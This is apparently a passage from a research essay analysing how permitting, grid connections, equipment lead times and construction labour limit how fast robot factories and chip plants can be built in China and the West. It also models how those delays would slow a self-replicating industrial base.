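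The company also registers its project with the local planning agency. Most private manufacturers only have to file the details, but projects in certain sensitive sectors need approval. Big energy users also need an energy review, which national rules issued in 2023 required for any project that would use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. At its full 60 MW, the robot plant would use that much in three and a half days.

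The National People's Congress' *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026), in force since 15 August, now sets the rules for environmental assessments. A project with major effects needs a full report, one with minor effects needs a shorter form, and one with minimal effects only has to register. The company writes the report or hires a firm to write it, and must consult the affected public before submitting a full report. The environmental authority then has 60 days to decide on a report or 30 days to decide on a form. Under the national list of project types issued in 2021, a machinery plant needs a full report if it uses at least 10 tonnes of solvent-based paint a year, so the robot plant's paint line could subject it to the longer review.

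The authority must refuse a project that conflicts with official plans or cannot meet emission standards. Where the local air or water already fails quality standards, it must also refuse any project whose pollution controls do not meet the area's improvement targets.

An approval lasts five years. A company that has not started building by then must request a new check, which should take ten days. A builder could therefore have many sites approved well before it needs them. But a major change to a plant's size, location or production process requires a new approval, which could delay robots that keep redesigning their factories.

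The builder needs planning permits for the site and the design, and then a construction permit. The building authority must issue the construction permit within seven days if the application meets the conditions. When the work is finished, officials inspect the plant for fire safety and compliance with the plans. A plant that pollutes significantly also needs a discharge permit before it starts up.

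### How the reforms save time

These steps used to take longer. China's State Council (2018) put the average approval time for construction projects at more than 200 days and began a trial that year to cut it to 120. In some places approvals could take more than 1,000 days, according to The Daily Star's *China to speed up construction project approvals in push for growth*. In 2019 the government set a national target of 120 working days, or about five and a half months.

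Local governments save some of this time by assessing land before they sell it. In 2017 Zhejiang province began offering "standard land", plots in industrial parks where officials have already studied geology, flood risk and other conditions. Officials also publish the standards for investment, energy use and emissions that the buyer must meet. Under the new Code, a company can submit a simpler assessment if its project is part of a plan that officials have already assessed.

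Some cities let a company start building as soon as it receives the land. Officials check its draft applications and drawings while the land sale is still under way, then issue the permits once the company has signed the contract. They still do much of the same work, but they do it before the official count of days begins, so a permit that appears to take one day may follow months of informal review.

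Shanghai also accepts written promises in place of some prior reviews. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *上海市建设项目环境影响评价文件行政审批告知承诺办法* (2026), a reissued city rule, lets an eligible company promise that its project meets the environmental conditions. If the paperwork is complete, officials approve the project immediately and check its environmental assessment within the next two months. They must revoke the approval if the project turns out to be ineligible or environmentally unworkable, so a company that starts building early may have to stop partway through.

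This procedure mainly covers projects that need only the shorter form. A draft revision would raise the number of eligible industries across the city from 15 to 75, including machining and other low-pollution manufacturing among the additions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *《上海市建设项目生态环境影响报告表行政审批告知承诺办法》（征求意见稿）编制说明*.

Other shortcuts would suit factories that build copies of themselves. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *什么是告知承诺制审批、打捆审批?* (2026), a guide for applicants, explains that several eligible projects of the same type can share one form and one approval. Chip makers in industrial parks can also make some expansions without prior environmental approval if they already hold a discharge permit, use no extra land and keep their main emissions from rising. They only have to file the form before production starts.

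### How far to trust the published times

The available figures measure very different things:

| What the figure covers | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on a full environmental report | 60 days | Legal limit |
| Decision on a shorter environmental form | 30 days | Legal limit |
| All approvals, mainly for housing and urban infrastructure | 120 working days | Government target, 2019 |
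| All permits for a standard warehouse in Beijing or Shanghai | 111 days | Estimate for a model case, 2019 |
| One construction-related permit for a private firm | 10 days (median) | Survey, 2024–25 |

As in Europe, the legal limits exclude the time a company spends preparing its assessment. In Shanghai they also exclude a technical review of up to 30 days, so a decision on a full report can lawfully take 90 days. The 120-day target applies mainly to housing and urban infrastructure (Beijing Municipal Commission of Planning and Natural Resources, 2019), so it may not describe factories well.

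The warehouse estimate comes from the World Bank's *Economy Profile of China*, part of the bank's former Doing Business ranking, which lists 18 procedures. The estimate is an average for Beijing and Shanghai. The World Bank's *China's Doing Business Success* (2020) gives 93 days for Beijing and 125.5 for Shanghai, after both cities had cut more than 40 days in a year. But the government was using the ranking to judge its reforms, which gave officials a reason to concentrate on the cases and cities it covered. The World Bank also warns that the ranking may not predict conditions for large companies.

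The World Bank discontinued the ranking after staff reported irregularities in the data for 2018 and 2020. Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a press report that investigators found changes to China's 2018 figures on starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. Those findings do not directly discredit the permit estimates.

The survey is more independent because firms reported their own waits. In World Bank (2025), 139 firms gave a number of days, and 22 of them had waited at least 60 days, including four that had waited at least a year. Another 12 were still waiting, so the median of 10 days is biased somewhat toward shorter waits. The median is also not weighted to represent all Chinese firms. According to World Bank (2025), the survey covered private businesses with as few as five employees, and only about a fifth of those approached took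 part. Many of their permits were probably for modest building work. The survey is good evidence that ordinary permits are often quick, but it does not show how long a large greenfield factory waits.

### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla's first Shanghai plant is the best-known example of Chinese speed. The main dates were:

- **July 2018:** Tesla signed an agreement with the city government.
- **October 2018:** It received approval to use 86 hectares in Lingang, an industrial area on the coast, according to Xinhua's *Tesla Breaks Ground on Gigafactory in Shanghai* (2019).
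- **December 2018:** Workers began preparing the site, The B1M (2019) reports.
- **January 2019:** Tesla held the groundbreaking ceremony.
- **September 2019:** Workers inspected the plant's power transmission equipment, as a photograph published by Caixin Global (2021) shows.
- **September or October 2019:** The plant made its first trial cars. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, count eight months from the groundbreaking, while Tesla announced trial production in October.
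- **December 2019:** Tesla delivered the first cars to employees. The plant was by then making more than 1,000 a week, according to Fortune (2019).

Fast permits probably saved Tesla several months. Site work began about two months after the land approval. If Tesla had waited the old national average of more than 200 days after that approval, it could not have started before May 2019. That average is only a rough comparison, since it covers many kinds of project and may include steps that Tesla completed before it had the land.

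Accounts of Tesla's project often say it took 168 working days. PMI's *Most Influential Projects 2020* (2020) counts them from permitting to the final electrical work, while Caixin Global applies the figure to construction. At five days a week, 168 working days is about eight months, which matches the time from groundbreaking to trial cars. The figure therefore leaves out most of the six months between the agreement and the groundbreaking, when Tesla was obtaining its land and first permits.

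Construction crews on priority projects in China often work nights and weekends, which shortens construction time. It is hard to tell how many months this saved at Tesla's Shanghai factory, partly because the company also saved time by installing a simplified version of a production line it already ran in California.

Local suppliers probably affected the factory's opening date less than its later growth. When deliveries began, only about 30% of the cars' parts came from China, and Tesla could import the rest while it found local replacements. Local suppliers may matter more for a robot factory. Denain and Rivière describe Chinese industrial clusters where component makers, assemblers and customers are close together and can improve parts quickly.

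The city's political backing helps explain why the permits came so fast. Tesla was the first foreign carmaker to benefit from a new policy allowing full ownership of a Chinese plant. Chinese state-owned banks lent it money, and the government exempted its locally built cars from a 10% purchase tax three days before the first deliveries. In return, Tesla's land contract required it to invest 14.08 billion yuan (about $2 billion) within five years and, from the end of 2023, to pay 2.23 billion yuan a year in taxes. If it failed to do so, it would have to give back the land.

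Reported build times can leave out the wait before construction. Tesla's second Shanghai plant, which makes large batteries, began production in February 2025, nine months after construction started but 22 months after Tesla announced the project. Tesla announced it in April 2023 and planned to start building by that September, but signed for the land in December 2023 and began construction in May 2024. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025) correctly counts the nine months from groundbreaking, while the city's *Tesla Shanghai Megafactory officially goes into operation* (2025) wrongly counts them from the land purchase. The reason for the late start is unclear, so it may not have been process delay.

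### Power built ahead of demand

Connecting a small business to the grid is very quick. In the World Bank's survey (2025), the median wait among 255 firms was two days, and the longest was 90 days. But 90 of those firms had power within a day, so they must have used existing lines. Doing Business estimated 32 days for a standard warehouse, whose connection was less than 1/400 the size of the robot plant's.

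Official targets for connecting large users are also short. In 2020 the central government told utilities to cut the time their own steps take to 22 working days for high-voltage customers with one supply line, and 32 for those with two, by the end of 2022. These steps include planning the connection, reviewing the design and inspecting the finished work. The targets exclude the customer's own construction, which for a 60 MW factory would normally include a substation. If utilities met the targets, their steps would take one or two months, compared with about two years for PJM's large-load study.

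Utilities can work this fast partly because they often have spare capacity. Local governments commonly bring roads, water and power to an industrial park before selling the plots. China has also built power plants ahead of demand. At the end of 2024 it had about 3,350 GW of generating capacity, while demand that year peaked at about 1,450 GW. Much of the difference was wind and solar power, which is not always available, but coal and gas plants also averaged only about half of their full output.

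A factory with a finished grid connection can still lose its supply if spare capacity disappears in a bad season. In August 2022, a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan, and the province ordered factories in most of its cities to close for six days to save electricity for households.

New power plants can have more trouble with the grid than factories do. In 2016, Chinese grid operators turned away about 17% of the available wind power, largely because developers had built wind farms faster than the grid could absorb the power. Since 2023, provinces such as Henan and Shandong have identified areas where the local grid cannot take more rooftop solar. An industrial base that built its own solar farms might have to use the power on site or wait for new lines.

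### Quotas and inspections

The central government restricts how many factories local officials can approve by limiting energy use, pollution and the conversion of farmland. For years it gave each province targets for energy use. In August 2021, it suspended energy reviews for new energy-intensive, polluting projects in parts of nine provinces where energy use per unit of output had risen. Companies planning such projects there could not build even if they had land and local government support. The central government is now replacing the energy targets with limits on carbon emissions, which would favour factories that run on clean power.

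Land quotas work in a similar way. The central government limits how much farmland each province may turn into building land, so that the country keeps at least about 120 million hectares of farmland. It uses satellite images to check for illegal building. Pollution limits apply even in Shanghai's fast procedure, where some companies must show which part of the city's emissions quota they will use.

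These quotas would matter more if the industrial base kept doubling. A city can usually find room for one favoured factory by giving less to others. If the number of factories doubled every year, they would soon use up any fixed quota of land or emissions, however quickly officials processed the applications. The central government would then have to raise the quotas or accept slower growth.

Central inspectors can also overrule local officials who favour a project. Since 2016, teams from Beijing have visited every province to look for environmental violations, including factories whose construction began without approval. They have criticised local officials by name and forced them to close plants. A mayor's support therefore gives a builder less protection if the project breaks national rules.

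### Permission as a choice of projects

Chinese governments use these controls to choose which industries grow. A project qualifies for Shanghai's fast environmental approval only if it complies with national and city industrial policy. The city's business plan for 2026 also calls for matching land more precisely to the industries the city wants, according to Yicai's *产业生态环境首次写入上海营商环境9.0版,带来什么利好?* (2026). A maker of advanced robots would probably fit these plans well. It could expect months of procedural delay in a well-prepared industrial park, and some of that time would overlap with design work and equipment orders.

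A builder that officials do not want is in a much weaker position. It cannot buy private land and apply for permits later, as it could in the United States, because it must buy the land rights from the government. It also needs power from a state-owned grid company. It can sue an agency that turns it down, but Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party. If one city refuses, the builder can try others, since local governments compete hard for investment, but that does not help much if the central government objects.

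In 2004, the steel company Tieben was building a huge private steelworks in Changzhou with the support of local officials, who had divided the project into 22 parts so that they could approve it without asking the central government. When the central government found out, it stopped construction. Police detained the company's founder, and the government punished several officials.

The same state powers that let China build quickly would make it hard for a private group to build an industrial base there in secret, since the group would depend on the state for land and electricity at every new site. If the central government supported the group, permits and grid connections would hardly slow it down, but officials could cut off the factories' power if that support ended.

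## How much of the build time is process and how much is physical work

Chinese factories open sooner than Western ones, and faster permits are only one possible cause. China approves the factories it wants within months, but its crews also build faster, and equipment can arrive late in any country. Separating these causes requires timelines that start and end at the same stage in every project. The best ones cover chip plants, which are harder to build than most factories, so their total times are a poor guide to the robot plant, but the differences between countries are still informative.

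### Building time once construction starts

VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, used an industry database to time 635 greenfield chip plants that companies built between 1990 and 2020. VerWey counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production:

| Region | Average, 1990–2020 |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days |
| South Korea | 620 days |
| Taiwan | 654 days |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 days |
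| China | 701 days |
| Americas | 736 days |
| Southeast Asia | 781 days |

Over 30 years, China built plants only about a month faster on average than the Americas, but the gap widened late in that period. The average build time for American plants rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the average for Chinese plants fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s, eight months less than the American average.

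VerWey partly blames permitting rules for the slow American pace. Pre-construction approval alone cannot explain those eight months, because the count begins when construction does, after the builder has obtained most of its permits, but permits and inspections during construction might explain some of them. C.C. Wei, head of the chip maker TSMC, complained in January 2025 that in the United States "every step requires a permit", according to South China Morning Post's *TSMC’s US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan*. Wei added that even after a permit is granted, things take at least twice as long as in Taiwan, which suggests that building is slow as well as approval.

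Plant size does not seem to explain why American plants took longer to build than Chinese ones. China built 32 plants in the largest class, which can start at least 100,000 silicon wafers a month, in an average of 655 days each. The United States built none that big. But the American average for the 2010s covers only 22 plants, so a few troubled projects could have raised it a good deal. VerWey also left out expansions of existing plants, which leading chip makers often use to add capacity.

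### Adding permits and design

Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on nearly 300 chip plants, counts from an earlier point, the start of permitting and design. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reproduces its figures:

| Region | Before construction starts | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7 months | 16 months | 23 months |
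| Europe | 10 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| United States | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |

The American plant finishes 19 months after the Taiwanese one because it starts construction eight months later and takes 11 months longer to build. On these figures, permits and design together account for about two fifths of the American plant's lag behind the Taiwanese one and about a quarter of the European plant's.

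The American total could be too low. Exyte estimates that permitting and design take 14 to 20 months, and the total includes only 14 months before construction starts. That is reasonable if builders finish the design and get the last permits during excavation. If some builders have to wait the full 20 months before starting construction, their plants take 44 months in total.

The figures are also one company's averages, from a talk by an executive, Herbert Blaschitz, and accounts of the talk differ on when the count ends. In Semiconductor Digest, it ends when the plant can start making wafers, but in Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, it ends at handover, when the builder passes the plant to its owner. Handover seems more likely, because VerWey's American plants took 30 months from construction to production in the 2010s, compared with 24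 in Exyte's figures, and the Taiwanese ones took 21, compared with 13. The extra six to eight months would be about right for installing and testing production machines.

A plant takes roughly 44 months from first application to first production in the United States and 27 in Taiwan, based on adding Exyte's figures for the time before construction to VerWey's for the time from the start of construction. Permits and design account for eight months of the 17-month gap, or just under half. Permits alone must account for less, since Taiwanese builders also spend less time on design. According to Blaschitz, their drawings leave out half of what a Western drawing would show, because the crews build such plants every day.

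Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) find in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that American permitting takes about twice as long as Taiwan's, partly because Taiwan sets maximum times for some approvals. The rest of the gap in build time comes largely from Taiwan's greater experience and from its crews working around the clock, which American and European crews do not do. Automation might close most of this part of the gap, since robots could work through the night anywhere and software could carry experience from one project to the next, but it would not shorten approval times.

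TSMC's site in Arizona shows how much experience can affect build time. The first plant took nearly four years, from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production around the start of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* gives nearly five years from groundbreaking, which is closer to the time since TSMC decided to build in 2020, and attributes the long timeline to labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers. TSMC now plans to build later plants on the site in about two years each, close to its pace in Taiwan. If it succeeds, it will have halved its construction time without any comparable change in the law.

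Some of that saving may come from process delays that TSMC had to go through only once. *TSMC's US plant unlikely to get latest chip tech before Taiwan* reports that, according to Wei, the company had to establish 18,000 rules at a cost of $35 million because regulations for building chip plants were lacking. The next plant can use the same rules.

### New and converted robot factories

A robot factory should be quicker to build than a chip plant. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, estimate that building one usually takes 10 to 12 months in China, and could take six to nine if demand were enormous and cost didn't matter. They expect it to take two years or more in most Western countries. They assume that people do the building and managing, so robots could shorten all of these times.

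The Chinese figure leaves out some of the process, because its main precedent, Tesla's eight months in Shanghai, is measured only from groundbreaking. For the Western figure, Denain and Rivière do not separate permits from construction. They regard the building as easier than setting up the production line inside it, because engineers have to install precision machines, check that they work to specification and develop the manufacturing process.

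A Western company can save more than a year by converting a car plant instead of building a new factory. Denain and Rivière estimate that a conversion takes 6 to 10 months. Their example is Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, which has 3 million square feet (about 28 hectares) of floor space. They put its change from petrol to electric vehicles at 8 to 10 months.

Conversion avoids both permits and physical work. The land already has industrial zoning, and the foundations, walls, roads and drains are in place. So is the substation, which may matter most, because a robot line that draws no more power than the old car line needs no new grid connection. The company may still need building permits for work indoors, and an air permit if the new equipment would raise emissions significantly. In the formula for the robot plant's opening time, the permits (P) and the hall (B) almost disappear.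 What remains is the wait for machines and the time to install them:

T ≈ M + I

The six to ten months also depend on M being short. A company that orders its machines only after choosing the building may have an empty hall for some time, although it can keep its old line running until the machines arrive.

The supply of car plants suitable for conversion is also limited. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space. That is about 37 plants the size of the one in Louisville, and each converted plant would stop making cars. Conversion can therefore get the first generation of robot factories running quickly, but an industrial base that kept doubling would soon need greenfield plants.

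During the Second World War, American car makers converted their factories, and Denain and Rivière find that yearly growth in tank output rose from 2.6-fold to 4.5-fold. There was almost no synthetic rubber industry to convert, and building one took four years, even with huge government funding and wartime urgency. Congress did not pass NEPA or the modern Clean Air Act until decades later, so those four years were mostly physical lead time with 1940s technology.

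### Waiting for equipment

Grid equipment and generators can take longer to arrive than permits. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) tracks transformers and switchgear, the devices that control and protect electrical circuits. Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing* summarises its findings in more detail. The gas turbine estimates come from Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute, in an interview with Utility Dive.

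| Equipment | Time from order to delivery |
|---|---|
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 24–32 weeks |
| Transformer above 20 MVA, Europe and North America | More than 12 months |
| Transformer of 100 MVA or more, Europe and North America | More than 24 months; 3–6 years in some cases |
| Small gas turbine | 18–36 months |
| Large gas turbine | About 5 years |

Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and the rating a factory needs is slightly higher than its demand in megawatts. The robot plant's 60 MW demand would require roughly 65 to 70 MVA, so its transformer would take more than a year to be delivered. If the builder ordered it on the first day, it could arrive before an American air permit was issued.

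Power Peak Digest reports that the Chinese manufacturer JSHP has delivered very large transformers to the United States within a year, while some American and European factories quote three to six years. Much of the Western wait is therefore time spent behind earlier orders rather than in manufacturing. Rystad expects lead times to shorten as manufacturers add capacity, though in November 2026 Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* still put some waits at more than three years.

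The shortage is also less severe for factories than for power plants. According to Power Magazine, the 274% rise in demand that Kahn cited applies to generator step-up units, the transformers that connect power plants to the grid. Demand for the substation transformers that a factory would use rose 116% between 2019 and 2025.

Gas turbines have the longest queue. In July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more (Penrod 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that all the world's turbine makers together can build 60 to 70 GW a year. At that rate, these two companies' orders alone would take the whole industry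 about three years to build, so a new buyer spends most of the wait while turbines for earlier customers are built.

Buyers who accept other machines can skip much of that queue. In April 2026 the supplier PROENERGY agreed to provide the data-centre company Crusoe with 13 generators of 50 MW each by summer 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*. The generators use overhauled aircraft engines, and two would more than cover the robot plant's demand after a wait of little over a year.

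All of this wait counts as physical lead time, because granting permits sooner would not shorten it. Suppliers can shorten it by expanding, as Binder argues, but some parts of the supply chain are hard to expand. Wood Mackenzie identifies the turbines' single-crystal blades, which must withstand extreme heat, as a key bottleneck.

The scarcest robot parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Published figures for them cover total output rather than delivery times. Denain and Rivière count about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal reducers made a year. A humanoid needs about six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so if all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, 30 times the number made in 2025.

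Reducers should be easier to scale up than chips, since they need no clean rooms and their tolerances are in micrometres, not nanometres. Denain and Rivière expect output to reach at least four times its current level by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. More complex hands would use up some of the gain. If most robots had them, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers.

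### Construction workers

Labour problems have delayed Western chip plants more visibly than transformer supply has. Fortune's *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that labour problems delayed full production at TSMC's first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC allocates $20 billion to Arizona expansion* reports that the site is still short of workers and that visa rules make the shortage worse.

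Chip plants need unusually large construction crews. Blaschitz estimates that a big plant takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, or 7,500 to 10,000 people working full time for two years. Exyte expects the United States to need roughly 60,000 more workers to build such plants by the end of the decade, and advises owners to start early to hire before their competitors do.

Simpler factories need fewer construction workers. Denain and Rivière assume 2,000 for a plant the size of a Tesla factory, or 40,000 for the 20 such plants that could make 10 million humanoids a year. The American construction industry employs about eight million people, so it could easily supply 40,000, although electricians and other specialists could still run short. Once robots can do this work, the labour limit will depend on how many robots are available.

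### Micron's timeline without permits

Both kinds of delay affected Micron's chip complex in New York. Micron had the permits it needed to start work when it broke ground in January 2026, 39 months after announcing the project, according to *Micron to break ground on $100bn megafab in New York* (Pattanaik, 2026).

Micron poured the first concrete in July 2026, more than a quarter ahead of schedule, Obando (2026) reports in *Micron pours first concrete at $100B New York chip fab*. The first plant is scheduled to start operating as early as the first quarter of 2029, with substantial output by 2030, according to the company's environmental statement as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Micron to begin work on USD100 billion New York megafab imminently*.

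The following division of the timeline is an estimate, because Micron has not published a schedule that separates permits from other causes of delay:

| Period | Length | Main activity | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 – October 2023 | 12 months | Design, site surveys and preparation of applications | Overlap of process and physical work |
| October 2023 – December 2024 | 14 months | Environmental reviews, subsidy talks, further design | Uncertain |
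| December 2024 – January 2026 | 13 months | Remaining reviews and permits | Process delay |
| January 2026 – February 2029 | 37 months | Site preparation, construction, installation and testing | Physical lead time |

It depends on four assumptions:

- **Design:** Micron needed a year of preparation before it could clear the site, even without permits. This fits its original plan to prepare the site during 2023.
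- **Subsidy:** Micron might have waited for its federal subsidy, which the Commerce Department finalised in December 2024, before committing itself.
- **Season:** An earlier approval would have let Micron clear trees straight away. Both October 2023 and December 2024 fall at or near the start of the colder months when clearing is allowed.
- **Construction:** The work would have taken 37 months whenever it began. Equipment would have arrived in time, and inspections during construction would have caused no delay.

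If every permit had been instant and Micron had been willing to build without a settled subsidy, it could have broken ground in October 2023 and started operations 27 months earlier. If it had waited for the subsidy, it would have gained only 13 months. The midpoint is 20 months, about a quarter of the 76 months from announcement to first operations. A 20-month gain would move the plant's opening from early 2029 to mid-2027.

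The upper figure is the less reliable of the two. If Micron could have started after six months of design, as Exyte's Taiwanese builders do, instant permits would have saved it 33 months. But the slump in memory prices gave Micron a reason to go slowly, and the company may have taken longer to design the plant because it knew the reviews would take time.

Micron attributed a later delay more to construction. In its final environmental report, it moved the opening of the first plant from 2028 to 2030, and Construction Dive quotes the company as citing the industry's experience of building greenfield chip plants in the United States. Micron still needed permits, so it had good reason not to criticise the officials who would grant them, but its explanation is consistent with the slow building times that VerWey found.

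Micron needed more approvals than most factories, so its 13 to 27 months are probably near the high end for a project that succeeds. For a typical American chip plant, Exyte's figures imply that instant permits would save at most 14 months out of 38, and only if design also took no time. If design took six months, they would save eight. Tesla would have saved even less construction time at Grünheide, where it built most of the factory while its application was pending.

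These shares are for construction by people. If robots could do Micron's 37 months of physical work in 12, and the time before groundbreaking stayed the same, the project would take 51 months. Instant permits would still save 13 to 27 months, but that would now be between a quarter and just over half of the total.

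## Whether waiting slows every doubling or only the first

A two-year wait for permission can delay a growing industrial base once, or it can slow every doubling. If a base that doubles annually loses two years only at the start, it will always be a quarter of the size it would otherwise have reached, but it will still double every year. If every new factory stands idle for two years, the growth rate falls and the gap keeps widening. The outcome depends mostly on whether the builder has already spent its money when the wait begins.

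### Growth when capital sits idle

Binder works out the cost of idle capital in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, using a model based on US government tables of what each industry buys and owns. In the model, all output left after replacing used-up materials and worn-out equipment becomes new buildings and machines.

The growth rate depends on the mix of industries because only some industries make things that can be used to build factories. In the fastest-growing mix that Binder finds, construction rises from under 5% of output to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. If new capital starts work the moment it is made, this economy grows at a rate of 0.788 a year and doubles in about 0.9 years. These figures assume robot bodies costing $30,000, plants that run around the clock except for maintenance, and no consumption. If plants ran only as much as they do today, doubling would take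 1.2 years.

In practice, steel bought for a factory produces nothing until the factory opens. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year wait adds only about 10% to the cost of capital. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same capital could have more than doubled in that time. Binder therefore adds the missed growth to the cost of each building and machine and calculates the growth rate again. Slower growth makes waiting less costly, so the calculation has to be repeated until the rate settles. These are the results, as growth rates per year:

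| Equipment lag | Buildings: no lag | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 years | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 years | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 years | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Even the slowest case, 0.46, means doubling every year and a half.

The lags in the table are effective lags, meaning the average time that invested capital sits idle before it starts to produce. They are shorter than the building time because the builder spends the money gradually. If spending is even, the effective lag is about half the building time. For a factory that takes six months to build, the first materials wait six months and the last hardly wait at all, so the average wait is three months.

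Binder thinks robot crews could build factories in three to six months. Even at the eight months Tesla needed in Shanghai, the effective lag would be only about four months, which changes the growth rate very little.

A wait for permission can be much worse than slow construction. If a finished factory waits two years for its grid connection, the building and all the machines in it sit idle for the full two years, even those installed last. Binder's table never delays equipment by more than half a year, so a single lag for all capital describes this situation better.

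Let r be the rate at which working capital produces new capital, and L the effective lag. The capital that starts work today was made L years ago, when the industrial base was smaller. If the base grows at a steady rate g, its size L years ago was exp(−gL) times its size today. So

g = r × exp(−gL)

Because g appears on both sides of the equation, it has to be found by trial. For example, with r = 0.788 and a two-year lag, g is about 0.37. At that rate, the base two years ago was 47% of its present size, and 0.788 × 0.47 is about 0.37.

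| Effective lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | about 2,600-fold |
| 3 months | 0.67 | 1.0 year | about 800-fold |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | about 40-fold |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | about 11-fold |

These illustrative figures assume that all capital sits idle throughout the wait. They are not Binder's results, although the formula comes very close to Binder's table when buildings and equipment have the same lag.

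A five-year wait adds only two years to the doubling time, raising it from 0.9 years to 2.9, because the factories already running keep producing capital for new projects while earlier projects wait. But long waits also take away most of the benefit of better machines. If machines produced new capital twice as fast, the doubling time would halve to 0.45 years with no wait, but with a five-year wait it would fall only to 2.2 years.

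The interview that Grilo introduced includes a forecast of roughly annual doubling even under "heavy regulation". On these numbers, that is possible only if regulation rarely leaves capital idle for more than a few months.

### Applying before the money is tied up

Waiting for permits might not slow every doubling. A builder can apply for a permit before buying steel, and an application costs little compared with a factory. The builder could apply years ahead and, in the meantime, spend its capital only on factories that already have permits. The wait would then add almost nothing to the effective lag.

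Suppose the robot plant can copy itself in a year and a permit takes five years. Its owner applies for one more plant in the first year, two in the second, and then four, eight and sixteen in the next three. For five years the owner has only one plant. After that, permits arrive as the owner needs them and the number of plants doubles every year, so the wait postpones growth by five years but doesn't slow it.

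The difficulty is the number of applications. At the start of the sixth year, with one plant running, the owner must apply for 32 more, the number it will be ready to build five years later. A year later it will have two plants and must apply for 64. With annual doubling and a five-year wait, the owner must apply each year for 32 times its present capacity. For an owner with one robot plant, that means 1,600 hectares of land and 1,920 MW of power.

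The multiple of present capacity that applications must cover is 2 raised to the power of the wait divided by the doubling time, so it rises steeply with the wait. If capacity doubles every year, a two-year wait, which is closer to what a well-chosen American site might need, requires applications for four times present capacity, and a ten-year wait requires about a thousand times.

Fixed fees would hardly matter. The Southwest Power Pool's fee and deposits for a large-load study come to $310,000 at most, so 32 applications would cost about $10 million. A deposit that rises with the cost of the project would matter far more. If each authority asked for 3% of the cost of a plant, the deposits on 32 plants would nearly equal the cost of the one plant the builder owns. That money would sit idle for up to five years, which the builder was trying to avoid.

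The builder would also need to secure land, perhaps by buying options on it. PJM already requires deposits and site control from power plant developers, and a fast-growing base would need power plants too.

Grid operators use such rules to discourage speculation. A company with one factory that requests enough power for 32 factories would look a lot like a speculator, even if it intended to build them all. It could make its requests more credible by completing a few doublings on schedule, but it would have to file many of its applications before then.

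Applying early also commits the builder to a design. Where a major change needs a new approval, as in China, robots that improved their factories every year would have to build a five-year-old design or restart the approval process. If the authority allowed it, the builder could reduce this problem by applying for generous limits on emissions and power and keeping later designs within them.

Zoning applications and environmental reviews are also generally public, so a builder who filed for 32 plants would reveal the scale of its plan years before it could carry it out, giving opponents those years to organise. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November and chose to limit development in 40 of them. In Grove City, Ohio, 55% of voters approved a requirement for a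 public vote on large projects, with thresholds of 50 acres, 20 MW and 500,000 gallons of water a day. The robot plant would exceed the acreage and power thresholds.

Hiding the owner's identity may not help a builder win approval. In December 2025, officials in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a data centre on a list of routine items for approval. Residents objected that they lacked real information about it, and in July, after a meeting of more than 12 hours, commissioners rejected it by five votes to one. By October the public still did not know who would have used the site, according to Sanchez. A builder could file through 32 separate companies, but residents might then distrust all of them.

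### How many projects an agency can handle

Applying early works only if the authorities can process all the applications. An agency might take five years over each application but handle any number at once. A builder who planned ahead could then double its number of plants every year. Another agency might decide each application in a month but handle only 100 a year, which would limit the builder to 100 new plants a year however early it applied.

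A cap on annual permits turns exponential growth into linear growth. With a cap of about 100 permits a year, a builder that started with one plant and doubled annually would have 128 plants after seven years without reaching the cap. The next doubling would need 128 permits and take 1.3 years, and each one after that would take twice as long as the last: 2.6 years, then more than five. Delay alone would lengthen every doubling by the same amount.

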